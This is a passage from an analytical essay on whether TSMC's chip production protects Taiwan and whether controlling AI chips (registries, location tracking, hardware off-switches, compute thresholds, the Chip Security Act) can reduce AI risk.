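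Other people want chipmaking spread across more countries, whatever the effect on the shield. Alex Capri, a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation who took part in the 2022 round-table with Chu, said "there needs to be diversification out of Taiwan". Chip buyers have a reason to want this whatever they expect China to do, since an earthquake could also interrupt supply. Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) even presents the shield as a danger to the United States. Liu describes critics in Taiwan who fear instead that sending too much research and leading-edge production abroad would erode the shield.

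### Whether a war would stop production

A conflict would almost certainly halt chip production in Taiwan. A fab needs constant power, imported chemicals and machines that foreign suppliers maintain, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. A blockade could therefore stop the fabs without damaging them. This matters for the argument that TSMC protects Taiwan, because a government that expected a short blockade and a quick surrender might also expect the fabs to work again afterward. Chen's point about foreign equipment suggests that this expectation would be wrong, at least for the most advanced chips.

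Production elsewhere would continue, and it will grow each year. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC's first Arizona fab was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits. A second fab, for 3-nanometre chips, should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to 张's Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. The third should start receiving equipment in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth in December 2026.

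If war came in 2027, the US would have one working TSMC fab two nodes behind the best in Taiwan, and perhaps another just starting up. It might still be unable to finish AI chips, because the chips made in those fabs would need packaging. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that a shortage of packaging was already limiting customers' growth. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but it gave no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion of investment there. Over the next decade, American fabs will reduce the damage a war would do, but they won't help much if war comes in the next year or two.

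China's own fabs would also keep running unless sanctions cut off their equipment and materials. They would supply large numbers of older chips and a small number of AI chips.

### Whether the loss would change a decision

China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwan than it did when McKinney and Harris wrote. US export controls already keep most of TSMC's best AI chips out of China. *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (Chen and Swanström, 2026) reports that Taiwanese firms have been struggling to compete with Chinese ones in older chips. Wu warned in the Taipei Times that a break in supply could hurt the US and its allies more than China. Threatening to destroy the fabs is a weak deterrent if the US would suffer most of the loss.

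China would still lose something in a war over Taiwan. Huawei has relied on chips made by TSMC, Chinese developers use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and the damage to China's trade would extend far beyond electronics. But that wider damage would occur even if Taiwan made no chips, so it isn't evidence for the silicon shield.

The same imbalance gives Washington a stronger motive to defend Taiwan. But Liu cautions that economic dependence doesn't automatically lead to a military commitment, and a president would have to weigh the loss of chips against war with a nuclear power. The history is also hard to interpret. The US sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, during a crisis over Chinese missile tests, when TSMC was still a fairly small company. Washington had reasons to protect Taiwan before chips became one of them, and would presumably still have some if chips stopped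 being a reason.

China's progress and US export controls therefore mostly weaken the claim that Beijing would hold back to protect its own chip supply. American fabs are slowly weakening the claim that other countries would defend Taiwan. The second claim is currently stronger.

### What Chu adds

Chu doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the silicon shield, so applying her work to it is inference. She has discussed why companies build factories in different countries. At the 2022 round-table, transcribed by Lin, she recalled the chief executive of UMC telling her during her doctoral research that the company had built a foundry in Singapore because many of its customers were worried about war in the Taiwan Strait. Chu thought diversification was in a firm's own interest, and mentioned TSMC's plans in the US, Japan and Europe as further examples.

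The UMC story shows that chip buyers were taking the risk of war seriously at about the time Addison was arguing that chips made war less likely. They may still have thought the shield had some value, since people insure against unlikely disasters. But the story suggests that some dispersal will happen without government pressure, which makes it harder to keep Taiwan irreplaceable.

Chu expected much less from American subsidies. The US share of world chip manufacturing had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, and she didn't think government incentives would raise it much any time soon. She thought the best Washington could do was to secure some niche production at home for sensitive defence systems. Capri disagreed, arguing that subsidies could succeed if the government treated the matter as urgent. He cited Sematech, the partnership that the US government and chip companies set up in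 the 1980s to compete with Japan.

Capri has been closer to the truth about what the US could attract. TSMC's Arizona fab does ordinary commercial production on a large scale. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reports that the fab will have made more than 100 million chips for Apple by the end of 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of processors from it. TSMC also plans to make 2-nanometre chips on the site and, later, chips on A14, the node after that. It plans to invest a total of $265 billion in 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. President Trump put the total at $365 billion in December, but Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports that the company stands by the lower number.

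Chu's broader forecast has been more accurate. 张 reports that TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan.

It is less clear how much the subsidies that Chu and Capri were arguing about contributed to the Arizona expansion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan that January. Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. The department and Wei each had an interest in the explanation they gave. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, or roughly $1 billion a quarter at its second-quarter revenue. A company with a margin of 67.7% can afford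 that, and customers who fear a war may well be willing to cover the cost. The expansion fits Chu's account of firms as profit-seekers better than it fits her forecast.

### How much Taiwan will let go

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed a "50-50" split, in which the US would make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan would supply the rest. Lutnick argued that this would make Taiwan safer, because the US could hardly defend the island while relying on it for nearly all its chips. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taipei had not agreed to the split and would not.

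TSMC's plans fall short of half. In April 2025, when its planned investment in Arizona stood at $165 billion, Wei said that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be there. The extra $100 billion should raise that share, but TSMC's building programme in Taiwan will limit the increase. Wei's figure is also not directly comparable with Lutnick's, which referred to chips for American use rather than TSMC's capacity.

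Taiwan's government can slow the move. It reviews large investments abroad, and in July 2026 it approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, according to Han (2026), in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*. Officials also said in 2025 that TSMC's overseas fabs must stay behind its best technology at home, at first by one generation and later that year by two. Arizona should be making 3-nanometre chips in late 2027 while Taiwan makes 2-nanometre ones, which fits a one-generation gap more easily. Either gap would delay the transfer of a given node but not prevent it. For example, A14 should enter volume production in 2028, and Arizona could have it once Taiwan's fabs were far enough ahead.

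Taipei's 2002 rules for fabs in China followed the same principle, and Chu found that firms often got around them. TSMC has less reason to evade the current rules, and the government can watch one very large company more easily than dozens of small ones. The pressure this time comes from the United States, which Taiwan relies on for its defence, so Taipei is more likely to relax the rules in negotiations than TSMC is to evade them.

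### Evidence that could separate the positions

Beijing may be holding back because it fears the US Navy or a failed landing, so peace doesn't show that the shield works. The best direct evidence about China would be internal planning documents or testimony showing whether its leaders weigh the loss of chips heavily. The October 2022 export controls offered a partial test, since they suddenly reduced what China could buy. If chips had been restraining Beijing, military pressure on Taiwan should have risen afterwards. But it had already jumped that August, when the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taipei, so the two causes are hard to separate.

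American behaviour will be easier to observe. The US will need Taiwan somewhat less as the second and third Arizona fabs open. If US arms sales and public commitments to Taiwan then weakened, and officials cited domestic chip supply as a reason, the critics who fear the loss of the shield would have been right. Steady support would favour either Wu's view or the view that chips never mattered much to the US commitment. To tell which is right, we would need to know whether the Arizona fabs could run for long without Taiwan. TSMC's customers have good reason to find out, and the terms on which they buy from Arizona may show what they think.

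## Whether controlling compute can reduce AI risk

Chu has said little about AI in public. In 2018 she gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, and a member asked her how new technology was affecting China's political and military power. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she talked mainly about quantum technology and semiconductors, which go into missiles as well as phones. She mentioned AI as another field in which the US still led, and said that if China overtook the US there would probably be "a very important shift in the balance of power". The University of Southampton's *Sino-U.S. geo-political competition, high-tech cold war* (2019) listed "artificial intelligence and security" among her research interests.

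Chu doesn't appear to have taken any position on compute governance, which means controlling AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit what AI developers do. The danger she described in her 2018 answer was that China might get ahead. People who favour compute governance are often more worried about what reckless or malicious developers in any country might do with AI, and addressing that concern can require different rules.

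### The case for governing through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling compute. Most of its 19 authors worked at universities and research institutes, and five worked at OpenAI, which such controls would cover. The paper argues that compute is easier to control than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably take the copies back. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them and an official can count them. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Very few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them.

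Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties in three ways. First, they could see what developers are doing. Cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and an international registry could record who owns which chips. Second, governments could change the allocation of compute, for example by giving more of it to beneficial projects or by slowing AI progress overall. Third, they could enforce rules through the hardware. One mechanism would limit the connections between chips, so that nobody could join too many for one training run. Another would let a risky run start only if several parties approved it.

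The paper doesn't recommend any particular one of these measures, and its authors disagree about which would be wise. In a shorter article, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that compute governance is particularly important because it is feasible. Feasibility is a good reason to start with chips, but it doesn't show how much of the danger depends on large numbers of them.

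### What advocates propose now

Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 would build the controls into the chips. One is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold a second processor that checks how the owner uses the AI chip. The owner could then prove to an outsider that they were following agreed rules without exposing private data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to disable chips altogether. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it would also stop harmless work on the same system. It favours chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

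Such enforcement is a long way from use. The throttling paper reports that existing mechanisms for it remain "largely policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture". Even a finished design would mostly go into new chips, and older chips would keep running for years without it.

Location tracking is much closer to practical use. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether 30,000 chips near one city form a single cluster, which matters more for detecting a large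 training run.

Nvidia already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the company will require cloud firms outside the US that rent out its chips to use it. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

### What the legal thresholds catch

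Current laws use compute to decide which models need extra testing. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls it a "useful proxy" for this purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

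Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed. The cluster then does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 30 times the EU threshold and three times California's. It would pass the EU threshold in about three days and California's in about 29.

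About 3,200 chips would be enough to reach the EU's compute threshold in 90 days, and about 32,000 would be enough to reach California's. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is equivalent to about 20 times the larger number. An export control can still do some good despite smuggling on that scale, because its purpose is to leave the rival with less compute. But a safety limit that nobody may cross could fail if one well-funded group gathered a twentieth of those chips in one place.

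Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Heim and colleagues say that the compute used to train leading AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a threshold that matched the largest model when it was set would be only a tenth of the largest model's compute about 18 months later. The European Commission can change its threshold, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Raising a threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it also exempts models that seemed dangerous enough to regulate a few years earlier.

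### Efficiency, running models and China's supply

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that progress in algorithms and hardware could weaken controls on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years the 90-day run above would fall just below the EU threshold and need only about 3,000 of today's chips. Supporters can reply that developers with the largest clusters benefit from the same improvements, so they will usually reach a dangerous capability first. Rules for those developers would give everyone else time to prepare. This seems right, but it means that controlling compute can only delay the spread of a capability. Some narrow models may be dangerous without needing much compute, and Sastry and colleagues accept that those need other rules.

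Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs, either by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies. Both legal thresholds count training compute, so a developer could do this without crossing them. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines whether it is feasible to govern this stage directly. Running models at a large scale still takes many chips, so a registry or reports from cloud companies would remain useful. But separate copies needn't exchange much data, so a developer could spread them across many small data centres, and limits on the connections between chips would hardly slow them.

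China's own chip production is a more serious problem for safety limits on computing power than its market share suggests. Huawei produces far less than Nvidia, but its 2026 output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is enough in theory for 27 simultaneous training runs at California's regulatory threshold, although Huawei's chips may work together less efficiently than this calculation assumes. American chip controls can therefore keep China behind and still leave it with enough computing power to train models that California would regulate.

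The usual argument for regulating American developers is that they have far more compute than Chinese developers and will probably meet the worst risks first, so rules for them would cover the nearest danger. This argument holds as long as they stay ahead, but rules strict enough to slow them would also shorten their lead. Officials who see AI mainly as a source of national power will resist such rules for that reason.

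### Who would hold the controls

A government that could switch off AI chips might use that power against critics, foreign companies or allies. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of compute governance. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and adding legal safeguards. Requiring several parties to approve any intervention would probably do more to prevent abuse, because no government could then act alone, but it would also make a quick response harder.

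*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that hardware safeguards would reduce the need to restrict who may use a model. That would help people who now depend on an AI company's permission. But someone would still have to write the rules the hardware enforces, and a small group of chip companies and governments would be best placed to do it.

### Commercial pressure and the chip monopoly

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses which mechanisms are technically feasible but doesn't model who would support or oppose them. Chu's research on an earlier set of controls offers some evidence on this. Applying that evidence to compute governance is an inference, since Chu hasn't made the argument.

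A supplier monopoly gives governments control only while production stays concentrated. In the case Chu studied, companies spread production for commercial reasons despite Taiwan's rules. The most advanced technology stayed in Taiwan, but if algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to train dangerous models on older chips. The spread of older chipmaking technology would then matter more for AI safety than for the race to build the most powerful model.

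The comparison is limited because Taiwan was trying to restrain dozens of firms and thousands of engineers, whereas a chip registry could begin with a few very large manufacturers.

Chu's history suggests that governments shouldn't rely on what companies tell them. Firms got around Taiwan's rules with undeclared help and offshore companies, and a registry based on owners' declarations would have the same weakness. This is an argument for hardware that can verify its own location, if buyers will accept it.

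### Why tracking looks like a Trojan

A chip that reports its location and accepts remote limits gives an outsider some of the same powers as the hardware Trojans Chu writes about. An important difference is that the seller has disclosed these powers, but the buyer still can't check that the chip does only what the seller says. Chu was concerned that China could carry out hardware Trojan attacks, and Beijing now says it fears something similar from American chips.

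On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, as Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* reported.

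The regulator's statement is not evidence that a backdoor existed. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare served that goal. But sincere or not, Beijing has a ready reason to keep tracked chips out of China if it can plausibly describe tracking as a backdoor.

The American proposal is now close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), this was the last approval the plan needed before the final text, but Congress still had to pass the bill. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip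 curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its name suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a lay reading of the version a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips back into place beforehand. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

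The semiconductor industry's main American trade group called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. Beijing's fear that tracking might lead to remote control is therefore reasonable, even if Beijing also has other motives.

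### Can a tool against a rival also support shared rules?

There is a fair case that controlling compute can reduce AI risk. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites during the Cold War because they distrusted each other. Export controls are already producing things that a safety agreement would need, including better records of where chips are and working software to locate them. Washington could also offer China better chips in return for accepting monitoring.

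The case against is that Washington is designing these tools to keep chips away from China. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said they were meant to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to tag every chip sent abroad. The Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad, unlike Cold War inspections, which applied to both sides. It would therefore not cover most AI compute, which is in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

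The case against compute controls is stronger for the bills now before Congress. They might help catch smugglers in Malaysia or Indonesia, but they would not help anyone detect a reckless training run in Texas, and they give Beijing no reason to put American monitoring equipment in its own data centres. The same technology could support a safety agreement if it were built into chips in both countries and neither government controlled it alone. Each side would have to let the other's experts examine its hardware, and the rivalry makes both less willing to do so.

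### Tests that would help

The value of controlling compute depends heavily on how long smaller developers take to catch up. To help measure this, developers could report how much compute they used to train each model alongside its results on tests of dangerous capabilities. Rules for the largest clusters would provide useful time if models trained with a tenth of the compute took several years to match the leaders, but little beyond early warning if they took only a few months.

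Chipmakers could test the hardware by giving working prototypes to independent teams, including Chinese ones, and paying them to defeat the controls or find hidden functions. If the teams failed, that would ease some of the doubts about enforcement and backdoors, but buyers would still need a way to check that later chips matched the prototype.

Washington could also test Beijing's objection to one-sided surveillance by offering to put the same monitoring in American data centres. If China still refused, the objection would look like an excuse. If China agreed to a small trial, there would be some reason to think that rivals could govern compute together.
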